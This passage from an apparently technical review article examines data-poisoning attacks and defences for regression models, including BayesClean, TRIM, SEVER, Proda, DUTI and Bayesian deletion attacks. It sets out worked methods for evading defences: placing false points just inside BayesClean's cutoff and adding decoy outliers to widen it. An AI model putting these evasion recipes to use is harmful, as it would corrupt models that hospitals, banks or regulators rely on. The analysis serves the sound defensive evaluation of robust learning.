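| 20% at r = 10 | Within 1.5s | 0 | 78 | 0.76 |
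| 20% at r = 10 | Within 0.5s | 0 | 33 | 0.31 |
| 40% at r = 2.4 (2σ) | All | 40 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 40% at r = 2.4 (2σ) | Within 1.5s | 40 | 47 | 0.41 |
| 40% at r = 2.4 (2σ) | Within 0.5s | 0 | 19 | 0.51 |

The wide band almost restores the true slope when the poison consists of gross outliers, while the strict cut discards most of the clean points that could have corrected the slope. When the poison is mild, the wide band removes only clean points and makes the model worse than it would be with no defence. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore cannot pick one constant that suits both.

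Even the strict cut only narrowly removes the false points, whose residuals are 0.80 against a limit of 0.64. If these points were only σ from the clean line, their residuals would be 0.40 and the limit 0.51, so the cut would keep them all.

The selection also affects unpoisoned data. The fitted line is then close to the true one, so discarding points evenly on both sides has little effect on the slope in a large data set. But the remaining residuals have a standard deviation only about 28% of the true noise's. A hospital that cleaned its dosing records this way and then used them to estimate its model's accuracy would expect errors less than a third as large as those its patients would face.

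## What did the experiments find?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their attack and BayesClean on four data sets. Loan contains interest rates from the platform Lending Club, Boston Housing contains house prices, and Appliances contains household energy use. The fourth, Heart Disease, comes from earlier work on poisoning.

| Data set | Features | Training records | Validation records | Test records |
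|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 16 | 9,868 | 2,960 | 6,907 |
| Loan | 88 | 3,361 | 1,008 | 2,353 |
| Heart Disease | 28 | 1,599 | 480 | 1,119 |
| Boston Housing | 13 | 253 | 76 | 177 |

The attacker poisons each training set in six batches of about 7.5%, so the experiments cover poison shares (ε) from 0% to 45%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data and averaged the results. They split the data randomly rather than by date because loans and energy use change over time, so a model trained on old records would do worse even without an attack.

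The experiments tested attacks on linear models for all four data sets and on small neural networks for two of them, Loan and Heart Disease. The attacks used an effectiveness weight (α) of 1, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 when there was no defence, and 1, 0.3 or 0.1 against the defences.

### Normalised error and defence gain

The experiments use two measures. The normalised error is

test MSE / average squared test label.

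Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale the labels to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the clean training data, so the divisor in the normalised error is close to 1. A model with a normalised error of 1 does about as well as one that always predicts the average label.

Defence gain is the percentage by which a defence lowers this error:

100 × (error without the defence − error with it) / error without the defence.

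A negative gain means that the defender would have done better to train on the poisoned data without a defence. A defence can make the error many times worse, but it can rarely do better than restore the clean model. In the running example (the artificial data around the line y = 0.8x), an attack with 40% of the points at 2σ raises the MSE from 1.44 to 2.29, so even a perfect defence would gain only 37%. If an attack raised the error by 15%, a perfect defence would gain 13%. A small positive gain against a stealthy attack may therefore be close to the best possible result, and gains at different values of α are not directly comparable.

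Carnerero-Cano and colleagues present their results in graphs, without tables of values. They describe the direction of each result and roughly where it changes, but almost never give its exact size.

### Damage without a defence

Without a defence, the model's error rose with α on all four data sets. The attack was designed to have this effect, so the result mainly confirms that α controls the error on real data with many features. Stealthy attacks did less damage than open ones, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that they still caused significant errors.

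### TRIM, Huber and SEVER

Even at α = 1, where the attacker ignores detection, some defences helped only at low poison shares (for example, below 15%) and otherwise made the model worse. Huber regression did badly at every α on every data set except Appliances. At α = 0.1, most defences had a negative gain.

The thresholds are approximate because the experiments tested only certain poisoned shares. The only share tested below 15% was 7.5%. A defence described as failing above 25% failed at 30%, the next share tested.

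Unequal training, rather than poison, may explain Huber's poor results. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let Huber regression train for up to 10,000 iterations but stopped the undefended linear model after 30 to 70. The undefended model's weights all start at zero, and those on features with little variation move slowly. On Loan, a weight on a feature with a tenth of the usual variance gets only about a quarter of the way to its final value in 30 iterations. Stopping early keeps these weights small, which may also protect them from poison. Huber did better on Appliances, where the undefended model trained longest and the same kind of weight would get about three quarters of the way. A fair test would have trained both models equally far.

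This objection does not apply to TRIM and SEVER, which used the same training settings as the undefended model, but they had a different disadvantage. The attacks poisoned up to 45% of the records, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM, SEVER and Proda to discard 40% of the records regardless of how many were poisoned. When only 7.5% of the records are false, a defence that discards all of them must also discard 35% of the genuine records. When 45% are false, even a defence that discards only false records leaves 5 of them among every 60 records it keeps.

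Müller and colleagues argue that a defence's quality should not depend too much on guessing the poison share correctly, and that a defence should not damage unpoisoned data. Fixing the assumed poison share at 40% makes both requirements harder to meet. On Boston Housing, it leaves 152 records to fit 14 weights (13 features and an intercept).

### What a fixed 40% does to TRIM

Discarding too many points can also help. The table gives the defence gains in the running example when the false points lie 2σ from the clean line and the training set is very large. TRIM always discards 40% of the data, and BayesClean uses its strict cut of half a standard deviation.

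| Poison share (ε) | MSE without a defence | Highest possible gain | TRIM's gain | BayesClean's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1.51 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 15% | 1.67 | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| 22.5% | 1.86 | 22% | about −60% | 4% |
| 30% | 2.05 | 30% | about −55% | 5% |
| 37.5% | 2.23 | 36% | about −45% | 6% |
| 45% | 2.41 | 40% | about −40% | 7% |

At a share of 7.5%, the false points have a residual of 1.93 on the fitted line, and about 11 clean points in every hundred have larger residuals. If the defender told TRIM the true share, its first round would discard only clean points. With a setting of 40%, TRIM discards those clean points and all the false ones, then recovers the clean line over the next few rounds. A large data set has so many clean points left that losing the extra ones hardly matters.

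As the poisoning rate rises from 15% to 22.5%, TRIM goes from a perfect result to a disastrous one. At 22.5%, TRIM discards 40 points in every hundred, but about 27 of them are clean points with larger residuals than the false points, so it discards only 13 of the 22.5 false points. The remaining false points pull the line further towards themselves, and TRIM takes the discarded ones back in later rounds.

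This matches the pattern that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report for real data, where TRIM, SEVER and Proda do well at low shares and worse at high ones. The fixed setting of 40% cannot easily explain the failures at high shares, because it is nearly right when the true share is 37.5%, and TRIM's failures occur close to where its setting is most accurate. The negative gains at low shares and α = 0.1 are harder to interpret, since they could come from stealthy poison, the loss of clean data or both.

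### Does TRIM fail when it knows the share?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also compared TRIM and BayesClean on artificial data in which 20%, 24% or 30% of the points were false. This time they told TRIM exactly how many points were false, so a wrong guess of that number could not explain its errors. TRIM began to miss false points at around 24%, while BayesClean still filtered them out at higher shares.

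The 2026 paper suggests that when the share of false points is high, the model may move so far towards them that clean points fit it as badly as the false ones, or worse. The paper leaves this idea for future work, but Carnerero Cano's thesis had already named it "poisonability". The thesis defines the term through the number of false points at which clean and false points have the same mean error on the poisoned model, and works it out for linear regression.

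In the running example, the two mean squared residuals on the poisoned line are

clean points: σ² + 3ε²r² / (1 + 2ε)²

false points: r² × (1 − ε)² / (1 + 2ε)²,

where r is the distance of the false points from the clean line. They are equal at these shares:

| Distance from the clean line (r) | Poison share at which the mean errors match |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (σ) | 0% |
| 1.8 (1.5σ) | 13% |
| 2.4 (2σ) | 21% |
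| 3.6 (3σ) | 28% |
| 10 | 35% |

In this arrangement, the share of false points at which their mean error matches that of the clean points never rises above 37%, however far out the attacker places them. A stealthier attacker needs a smaller share, and at a distance of σ any number of false points will fit better than the average clean point. The threshold of 24% is therefore specific to the artificial data in that test. TRIM can also fail before the mean errors match, because it ranks individual points and some clean points have residuals far above the mean. At a distance of 2σ and a share of 20%, it removes only clean points in its first round.

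There is good evidence that trimming fails when poison is both mild and plentiful. The failure occurs on real data and in an artificial test that favours TRIM, and the algebra of least squares predicts it.

### BayesClean's advantage

BayesClean's gain was steadier than that of TRIM, SEVER and Proda, and sometimes rose with the share of poisoned data. At low shares and against open attacks (α = 1), it was competitive with the others. When the share was above roughly 20% to 30%, it did better than most of them, including against stealthy attacks.

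The running example shows the same trend, with BayesClean's gain rising from 1% to 7%, partly because the attack does more damage at higher shares and so leaves more to repair. These gains are still small compared with the best possible ones. TRIM at 15% restores the clean line completely, while BayesClean repairs less than a fifth of the damage.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute BayesClean's advantage to its use of the model's uncertainty, which they think can be more robust than the model's error when much of the data is poisoned. Their experiments cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that BayesClean does better because it discards more data. It ranks points in nearly the same order as TRIM's first round but discards many more of them. In the running example, with 40% of the points false at 2σ, BayesClean discarded 81% of the points, while TRIM, SEVER and Proda always discarded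 40%.

The experiments did not compare BayesClean with TRIM set to discard the same number of points. In the running example at a share of 40%, TRIM set to discard 81% would start as BayesClean does, by removing every false point and moving the slope from 0.48 to 0.51. TRIM would then repeatedly select the points closest to the new line from the full data and fit again, and the false points would get further from the line in each round. After about 20 rounds in a very large data set, the slope would be near 0.72 and the MSE within 0.06 of the clean model's, compared with 0.71 above it for BayesClean. With less data, TRIM could stop sooner. Still, TRIM could outperform BayesClean here just by discarding as many points, even though it doesn't estimate uncertainty.

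A comparison with iTrim, which also needs no preset rejection rate, would have been useful too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cited the paper that introduced iTrim but did not test the method. Huber regression had done comparatively well on the Appliances dataset, but they also left it out of the comparison with BayesClean.

BayesClean's two constants are set to 0.5 and 1.5 in all the experiments, but to 1 and 2 in the illustration of how the method works. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values or show how the results change with them, which is a further reason for doubt. In the running example, when the share is 40% and the distance is 2σ, a cut at 0.5 standard deviations removes all the false points, but a cut at 1 would remove none of them.

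The experiments measure the error of the final model, but not how many false and genuine records BayesClean removed. The strict cut would keep about 96 of 253 clean Boston Housing records with normal noise. Losing this much genuine data could be a serious drawback for a hospital or bank that has few records and may never be attacked.

### Proda with groups too small to fit

The results for Proda are weak evidence of how well it works as its inventors designed it. Wen and colleagues require each of its random groups to have more points than the data set has features, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used groups of 5 to limit computing time. All four data sets have at least 13 features, so every group was too small.

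Five loan records are too few to determine a model's 89 weights, because infinitely many models fit them perfectly. Training picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily, or stops before reaching it. A model trained on a clean group can therefore still be a poor guide to which other records to trust.

The number of groups that Proda needs is

log(0.00001) / log(1 − (1 − ε)^γ),

where γ is the group size and 0.00001 is the accepted risk that no group is clean. At an assumed poison share of 40%, 143 groups of 5 are enough. Valid groups would require far more:

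| Data set | Smallest valid group | Groups needed at ε = 20% | Groups needed at ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 14 | 256 | about 14,700 |
| Appliances | 17 | 506 | about 68,000 |
| Heart Disease | 29 | about 7,400 | about 31 million |
| Loan | 89 | about 4.9 billion | about 6 × 10²⁰ |

The calculation is infeasible on any computer for Loan at a share of 40%. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues could have used valid groups for Boston Housing, and probably for Appliances, because fitting tens of thousands of small linear models takes little computation.

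The minimum group size might have been too small for good results. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, Proda with small groups did worse than TRIM on three of four data sets, and its results levelled off only when the group size approached the square of the number of features. For Boston Housing, that would require groups of about 169 and about 3 × 10¹⁷ draws at a poisoning share of 20%. The experiments show that Proda is impractical for data with many features, but not that BayesClean is better than a properly configured Proda.

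### DUTI and the eight trusted houses

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items) did well on three data sets and badly on Boston Housing. It is the only defence in the comparison that uses a trusted set, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues draw its results with a dashed line to mark the difference. They gave it trusted records equal to about 3% of each training set:

| Data set | Trusted records | Weights in the linear model |
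|---|---|---|
| Loan | 101 | 89 |
| Heart Disease | 48 | 29 |
| Boston Housing | 8 | 14 |
| Appliances | 296 | 17 |

Boston Housing is the only data set with fewer trusted records than weights. With only eight trusted houses, the model's 14 weights can change in at least six independent ways without changing the predictions for those houses, so an attacker could distort the model in ways that the trusted records do not reveal. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not explain the failure, but this explanation is consistent with their results. They could have tested it by giving DUTI 20 or 30 of the 76 validation records.

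Elsewhere, two features of the set-up may have made DUTI look better than it is. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) assumes that the trusted set is too small to train a good model on its own. For Appliances, 296 clean records are plenty for a model with 17 weights, so a defender could ignore the poisoned data altogether. The trusted records also came from the validation set, on which the attacker maximised the model's error, so the damage should be especially visible there. It might be harder to detect with a defender's own trusted examples, which the attacker has never seen.

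### Neural networks

The neural networks had two hidden layers, with 32 and 8 units. Poisoning raised their test error more than it raised the linear models' error, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that networks are more vulnerable. On the Loan dataset, TRIM, Huber and SEVER also gave smaller gains with networks than with linear models.

BayesClean was competitive in most of these tests and was most useful when the attack was stealthy and a large share of the data was poisoned. But negative gains were common enough that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concluded that networks are harder to defend and need further research.

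The two kinds of model are hard to compare fairly. On Loan, the attacker improved each batch 150 times against the network and 120 times against the linear model, and the network trained for 90 steps instead of 30. The network also has 3,121 weights, nearly as many as there are training records, so it can fit false points more easily. Any of these differences could contribute to its higher error. Two data sets are also too few to show that neural networks in general are more vulnerable to this attack.

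### Replaced records and clean scaling

The false records replace genuine ones instead of being added to them, so the attack is somewhat stronger than the threat model implies. With limited data, the error of least squares exceeds the noise by a fraction roughly equal to the number of weights divided by the number of records. On Boston Housing, the six batches reduce the genuine records from 253 to 139, which would raise this excess from about 6% to 10% of the noise. On Loan, it would rise from about 3% to 5%. These increases are too small to explain large errors at high poison shares, but they could affect comparisons where the stealthiest attacks do little damage.

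Replacement is also realistic for some attacks, such as when a hijacked sensor sends false readings in place of true ones. But someone who submits extra patients to a medical database does not delete any. To make 45% of the Loan dataset false by only adding records, an attacker would have to add 2,750 false records to the 3,361 genuine ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scaled all the data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean training set. A real defender would have to calculate these from the poisoned data, but the researchers left attacks on the scaling step for future work. Scaling matters for neural networks, and also for the linear models in these experiments, because they trained for only 30 to 70 steps and scaling affects how far each weight moves in that time. It would make no difference to the predictions of a linear model with an intercept, no penalty and enough time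 to train. The published results could understate or overstate the damage to a victim who scales poisoned data, by an unknown amount.

### Independent evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments independently. Carnerero Cano's thesis from December 2023 gives an earlier account of the stealthy attack and the Bayesian defence, but it comes from the same research project.

Weerasinghe and colleagues' tests on nonlinear regression support the finding that defences against outliers can do more harm than good. BayesClean's advantage has no comparable outside support. The evidence for it is limited to four data sets, one pair of constants, and comparisons with defences that discarded fewer records than BayesClean did or, in Proda's case, used groups too small to fit a model.

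## Can an attacker defeat Bayesian cleaning?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed BayesClean in response to their own attack, but they did not then adapt the attack to evade it. Their results therefore do not show how BayesClean would perform against an adaptive attack.

### One attack for every defence

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute the poison against an undefended model, and the same points can get past several kinds of defence. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which defence the victim uses, although the researchers concede that knowing it might make the attack more effective.

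A general attack was enough to expose weaknesses in TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER. BayesClean mostly withstood it, but an attack designed without knowledge of BayesClean is a weaker test. The threat model lets the attacker know everything except the defence, which is odd because BayesClean and its two fixed constants are now published. *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) showed that, in classification, attackers who plan for such filters can get past them.

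### Hiding inside the cut

The running example (artificial data around the line y = 0.8x) shows what an informed attacker could do. The figures come from the same idealised arithmetic as before. BayesClean uses the interval version of its rule with the strict cut of half a standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker controls 40% of the data and places the false points at a distance of r = σ from the clean line. Their residuals on the fitted line are then 0.40, within BayesClean's cut of 0.51. Of every 100 points, BayesClean keeps all 40 false ones and removes 41 of the 60 clean ones. This raises the poison share (ε) from 40% to 68%. The attack had already lowered the slope from 0.80 to 0.64, and cleaning lowers it further to 0.57.

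The MSE on clean data is now 0.44 above the clean model's. With no defence it would be only 0.21 above.

Setting the false points' residual equal to the cut gives the greatest distance at which they survive:

r = σ × (1 + 2ε) / √(4 − 5ε − 2ε²).

False points at a distance of σ survive once they make up more than about 28% of the data. At a share of 40%, the limit is 1.67, or 1.4σ. The table compares attacks just inside the limit with the 2σ attack, which BayesClean does remove:

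| Poison share (ε) | Distance from the clean line (r) | Slope without a defence | Slope after BayesClean | Rise in clean MSE without a defence | Rise in clean MSE after BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 (0.8σ) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 1.2 (σ) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 1.65 (1.4σ) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 2.4 (2σ) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

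An attacker who knows about BayesClean would move the poisoned points from 2σ to 1.65σ. This halves the damage to an undefended model but increases the damage to a defended one. At 1.65σ the points are inside BayesClean's cutoff by less than 0.01, so a real attacker would leave a wider margin.

The attacker could also widen the cut by adding a few large outliers, because BayesClean learns one noise level for all records and the outliers raise it. Suppose 30% of the data are false points at 2σ, and another 10% are decoys at x = 0 with labels of 6 and −6. Labels of that size are normal near the ends of the range, so a check on the labels alone would not catch them. Without the decoys, the cut would be 0.66 and BayesClean would discard the false points, whose residuals are 0.96. With the decoys, the cut is 1.14, so BayesClean discards all the decoys but keeps all the other false points. The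 slope ends at 0.38 and the clean MSE doubles, whereas the MSE would rise by about half with no defence.

Decoys are conspicuous, and a defender who noticed them might throw away the whole data set. But BayesClean rejects more than half the records even without an attack, so a long list of rejected records does not by itself indicate one.

With a stricter cut of 0.3 standard deviations, BayesClean would remove the false points at σ, but it would keep only about 11 of the 60 clean points. The attacker could still respond by moving the false points closer to the line, though they would then do less damage.

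The published experiments may never have included points this close to the line. Their lowest effectiveness weight (α) was 0.1, and in the running example an attacker with that setting places the first batch about 2σ from the line, outside the cut.

This arithmetic does not show that BayesClean would fail on the loan or house-price data. Real data sets have many features and limited records, and their noise may not be normal. The attacker in the example also knows the clean line and the noise level exactly. To test BayesClean on real data, researchers could add a penalty to the attacker's objective for every false point whose residual exceeds half the predictive standard deviation. The residual and the standard deviation both change smoothly as the false points move, so the existing gradient method should be able to handle the penalty.

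### Steering a posterior with genuine records

BayesClean judges each record by how well it fits. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who deletes some genuine records and duplicates others, without adding false ones, to move the victim's posterior towards one of the attacker's choosing. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the data and the model, and that the victim suspects nothing. It limits both the total number of changes and the number of copies of any single record.

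They describe an attack by giving each record a whole number wᵢ, which is 0 for a deleted record, 1 for an unchanged one and 2 for one that appears twice. The victim's posterior is then proportional to

prior × (likelihood of record 1)^w₁ × … × (likelihood of record n)^wₙ.

The attacker wants to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the target and this posterior. Choosing the best whole numbers is a hard combinatorial problem. If the weights can be fractions, though, the problem is convex, so it has no false valleys to trap the search. The gradient for each record is also simple:

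average log-likelihood of the record under the current posterior − the same average under the target.

A positive value means that the record fits the current posterior better than the target, so the attacker lowers the record's weight. The attacker estimates the gradient from samples of both distributions, takes a step, and repeats, finally rounding the weights to whole numbers. This attack can be used against any Bayesian model that can be sampled.

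Carreau and colleagues tested an attack on 404 records from the Boston house-price data, aiming to hide the effect of the number of rooms. With 30 changes, about 7% of the data, the average estimate of that coefficient fell from 3.2 to 0.8, while the coefficient for a house's age barely changed. The attack deleted records of expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. It worked almost as well when the attacker guessed the victim's prior wrongly.

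The most striking example is a trial of microcredit with 16,560 Mexican businesses. On the original data, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71, and its 95% credible interval (the range that contains the effect with 95% probability, under the model) included zero. After 20 changes, which affected 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. This result might lead a policymaker to expand a programme that had shown no benefit in the original data.

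The result is less dramatic than it sounds from the tiny percentage. The original estimate had a standard deviation of 6.02, so the attack moved it by less than two standard deviations, and the new interval only just excludes zero. The trial also contained at least one business so extreme that removing it alone would noticeably raise the estimate. In simulations with 100 records, ten changes had almost no effect when the noise was low, but moved an estimated slope from about 0.3 to about 0.05 when the noise standard deviation was 1.

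### Aiming at one number or one decision

An attacker rarely cares about the whole posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, let the attacker specify only the quantities that matter. To move one coefficient, the attacker minimises the squared gap between its posterior mean and the target value. The gradient for each record is then

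2 × gap × covariance between the coefficient and the record's log-likelihood.

If the coefficient is too high, the attacker removes records whose likelihood rises with the coefficient. The attacker still knows the data and the model, and only deletes or copies records. The attacker's objective is not generally convex, so the search may stop at a suboptimal solution.

In Naveiro and colleagues' first real example, a regulator uses soil samples from 152 sites along the river Meuse to study whether frequent flooding goes with high zinc levels. The flooding coefficient is 0.42, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.66. An optimised attack that deletes 20 sites reduces it to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. When the researchers instead deleted the 20 sites that individually most supported a flooding effect, the median was still 0.27 and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of those sites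 were among the 20 in the optimised attack.

In a second example, the attacker targets a regulator's decision about whether a house in Lake County, Minnesota, needs work to reduce its radon level. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188 under the model, so the regulator orders the work. The attacker can delete any of the 919 homes in the survey except those in Lake County. Deleting seven lowers the expected cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision. Deletions in other counties have an effect because the model estimates each county's radon level partly from data on the others.

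Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision was fairly close. The attack had to change the expected cost by only about 9%, but a budget of six homes was not quite enough. In a simulation with a more ambitious goal, moving a coefficient from about 2 to 0, the attacker had to change roughly half of the 200 records. Small deletions can therefore reverse close decisions, but they may not be able to ruin a useful model.

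Deleting records also requires a different kind of access from submitting false ones. Someone who controls the database could delete any record, but a hospital in the Warfarin consortium could leave out only its own patients.

### Would the predictive variance reveal a deletion?

BayesClean cannot reject a record that an attacker has deleted. It could detect the deletion indirectly if the predictive variance rose, but the variance is more likely to fall. The most influential records tend to lie far from the regression line, so the remaining data fit the line more closely once they are removed.

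In the running example, suppose the attacker adds no points and deletes the 10% of genuine points that raise the slope most. The slope falls from 0.80 to about 0.70, and the learned noise standard deviation falls from 1.20 to about 1.06. BayesClean was designed on the expectation that poison would increase the model's uncertainty, but this attack reduces it. The cut therefore becomes narrower, and it is centred on the wrong line.

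The radon attack had a similar effect. Naveiro and colleagues attributed about 173 of the fall in Lake County's expected cost to a lower predicted radon level and 46 to a smaller predictive variance. The smaller variance helped the attacker by making very high radon readings seem less likely.

A defender who knew the noise level from an earlier, clean data set might notice the microcredit attack, because it changed the noise estimate considerably. But the attacker can include the noise level in the target. In a version with only one deletion and a modest goal, the search did not select the most extreme business because removing it would have changed the noise estimate too much.

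Copied records are easier to find because a defender can search for exact duplicates. BayesClean might also reject copies of an outlier, such as the house with many rooms and a middling price that the Boston attack duplicated. But Carreau and colleagues point out that real data often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can succeed by only deleting records.

An attacker can also target the model's uncertainty. Naveiro and colleagues changed half of 200 records and raised the posterior variance of one coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while keeping its posterior mean within about 0.15 of the original. BayesClean would hardly react even to such an increase in a large data set, because uncertainty about the weights makes up so little of its predictive variance.

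### Would a more robust Bayesian model help?

One possible repair is to replace the normal distribution for the noise with one that has heavier tails, such as Student's t. The model then expects occasional large errors, so an outlier pulls the line less. In the fit, a record with residual u gets the weight

(ν + 1) / (ν + u²/s²),

where s is the scale of the noise and a smaller ν means heavier tails. This would blunt the decoys, up to a point. With ν = 4, once very distant points make up a fifth of the data, s grows along with them and the protection fails.

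Heavy tails do not help against mild poison. In the attack at r = σ with a share of 40%, if ν = 4 and s is about 1.03, each false point gets a weight of 1.20, while a clean point 2.4 from the fitted line gets 0.53. The poison therefore gets more weight than many genuine records. Heavy tails may be more useful against deletions, since they reduce the influence of the outliers an attacker would most like to remove. The regression experiments on deletion all assumed normal noise, so they do not test this.

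A defender could instead reduce the weight of the likelihood by raising every record's likelihood to a power below 1. This makes the model less certain but, with a nearly flat prior, barely changes its average prediction. In the earlier case, where the true slope lay about 31 standard deviations from the estimate, a power of 0.1 reduces the distance to about 10 standard deviations, so the model still gives the true slope almost no probability. The defender could also learn a separate weight for each record, but if the weights depend on how well each record fits, mild poison again keeps much of its influence because it fits fairly well.

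The third option is repeated cleaning, which can work when outliers hide one another, as the extra rounds of SEVER did in the spam-filtering tests. In the running example with r = σ, it makes the result worse. After the first pass of BayesClean, the fitted line is so close to the false points that a second pass keeps all 40 of them and only about 4 clean ones. The slope settles at 0.56, the slope of the line through the false points.

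The best experimental evidence is for a strong prior. Carreau and colleagues repeated the house-price attack on a model whose prior for the rooms coefficient was centred on 3.0:

| Prior for the rooms coefficient | Estimate before the attack | Estimate after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 3.15 | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Centred on 3.0, variance 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| Centred on 3.0, variance 0.01 | 3.10 | 1.38 to 1.59 |

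The ranges cover attacks computed with different assumptions about the prior. Even the strongest prior preserved only about half of the estimate, and it was helped by being centred close to the value in the clean data. A strong prior centred on the wrong value would distort the model even without an attack. BayesClean's prior is centred on zero and almost flat, so it offers no such protection. A defender who wanted a stronger prior would have to get it from experts or earlier data that the attacker could not have altered.

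## What can be guaranteed, and what does trusted data add?

The strong prior in the house-price attack helped because it added information from outside the poisoned data. Without such information, every defence has limits that a better method cannot remove.

### When half the data may be false

Suppose that 50 of every 100 points follow the running example's true line, y = 0.8x, and that an attacker adds the other 50 with the same noise around y = −0.8x. The defender would have the same data if y = −0.8x were the true line and the attacker had added the points around y = 0.8x. Any method would therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in at least one of them its slope would be off by at least 0.8. The MSE on clean data would then be at least 5.3 above the clean model's 1.44. A steeper false line could increase the error further.

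A defender can use outside information to tell which of the two lines is correct. Knowing that the slope must be positive is enough. So is a single trusted record at x = 5, where the lines predict 4 and −4. Noise would put that record closer to the wrong line only about once in 2,300 cases.

### Error that remains below half

A similar argument works when most of the data are genuine. Suppose the poison share (ε) is 20%, or 20 false points for every 80 genuine ones, and the true slope is either 0.80 or 0.49. The two possible clouds of 80 genuine points overlap so much that 60 of the points could belong to either. The attacker adds the 20 points that only the cloud for the other slope would contain, so the defender gets the same 100 points whichever slope is true.

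In general, two lines become indistinguishable when the fraction of genuine points that differs between their clouds is ε / (1 − ε). For the running example, with unlimited data, this gives the following limits:

| Poison share (ε) | Slopes that could produce the same data | Unavoidable rise in clean MSE in one of the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 and 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.80 and 0.49 | 0.20 |
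| 30% | 0.80 and 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.80 and −0.34 | 2.7 |
| 45% | 0.80 and −1.31 | 9.2 |

Collecting more data would not lower these figures, nor would knowing the noise level or the share of poisoned points. When that share is 10%, about four in five of the poisoned points lie within 2σ of the true line, so the attack is also fairly stealthy.

Plain least squares gives the slope halfway between the two candidates, because the combined data are symmetrical around it. Its error therefore equals the limit in the table, so no defence can reliably do better than undefended least squares against this particular attack.

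### What robust statistics proves

The oldest guarantee concerns the breakdown point, the smallest share of false records that can push a fit arbitrarily far from the truth. For ordinary least squares, it is practically zero. Least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, fits a fixed number of records, chosen to make the total squared error as small as possible, and ignores the rest. If it keeps about half of the records, its breakdown point is close to 50%. TRIM searches approximately for this fit.

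A fit can be very wrong without breaking down in this sense. In the running example, trimming 40% of the data left a slope of about 0.33 instead of 0.80. The guarantee also assumes that the records kept always determine every weight. A data set with only three houses in some district violates this assumption, because a few false houses there could determine the district's weight by themselves.

More recent theorems bound the error. In the 2019 version of their paper on SEVER, the defence that filters gradients, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the gradients of the genuine records have limited variance in every direction. If the poison share ε is small enough, SEVER finds weights at which the average gradient on clean data is at most a constant times √ε in size. If the loss curves upwards everywhere, as in least squares with enough varied data, the excess loss is at most a constant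 times ε. The constants are too loose to give useful bounds when the poison share is 20% or 40%.

Stealth alone cannot invalidate SEVER's guarantee, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind such guarantees usually fail in practice when attackers try to avoid detection. SEVER's theorem allows any false points, however inconspicuous, and its condition on gradients applies only to the genuine ones. The guarantee can still fail if the share of poisoned points is high or the genuine data are irregular.

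*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gives a polynomial-time method that tolerates false features as well as false labels. Its error is close to that of the best linear model when the poison share is small. The method assumes that no weighted combination of the features has very heavy tails. One way to measure how heavy the tails are is to divide the combination's average fourth power by the square of its average square. This ratio is 3 for a normal distribution centred on zero, but 100 for a feature that is 1 for 1% of houses and 0 for the rest. The loan and house-price data contain categories coded in this way. The paper also proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. An attacker with 1% of the data can contradict all the information about a weight if only 1% of the records carry any.

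Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) proved in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* that even when most of the data may be false, a method can return a list of candidate models, at least one of which is close to the truth. The length of the list is at most a constant times one over the share of records that are genuine, regardless of how many records there are. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, because the exponent in its running time grows with the eighth power of one over the genuine share. It also requires features that are rarely close to zero in any direction, but a feature for a rare category is zero in almost every record. The defender still needs outside information to choose from the list.

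### A guarantee for each prediction

Certified regression guarantees that a particular prediction will stay within a chosen range unless more than k training records change. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) obtained such guarantees without assuming a particular data distribution or type of model. They adapted a classification method that trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

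Suppose the letting agent has records of many more flats and uses a fixed rule to divide the records into five parts. Five models, each trained on one part, predict rents of 900, 930, 950, 980 and 1,060 euros for a 60-square-metre flat. The agent uses the median, 950, and wants to know whether an attacker could push it above 1,000. Treating each prediction as a vote for "at most 1,000" or "above 1,000" turns the regression problem into a classification problem.

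Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, and therefore one model. In the worst case, that model's prediction becomes arbitrarily large. Four models now predict at most 1,000, and three must continue to do so to hold the median there. The guarantee therefore covers one change. For an odd number T of models, the formula is

k = (number of models within the limit) − (T + 1)/2.

The agent can calculate a lower limit the same way and use the smaller k. Replacing a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

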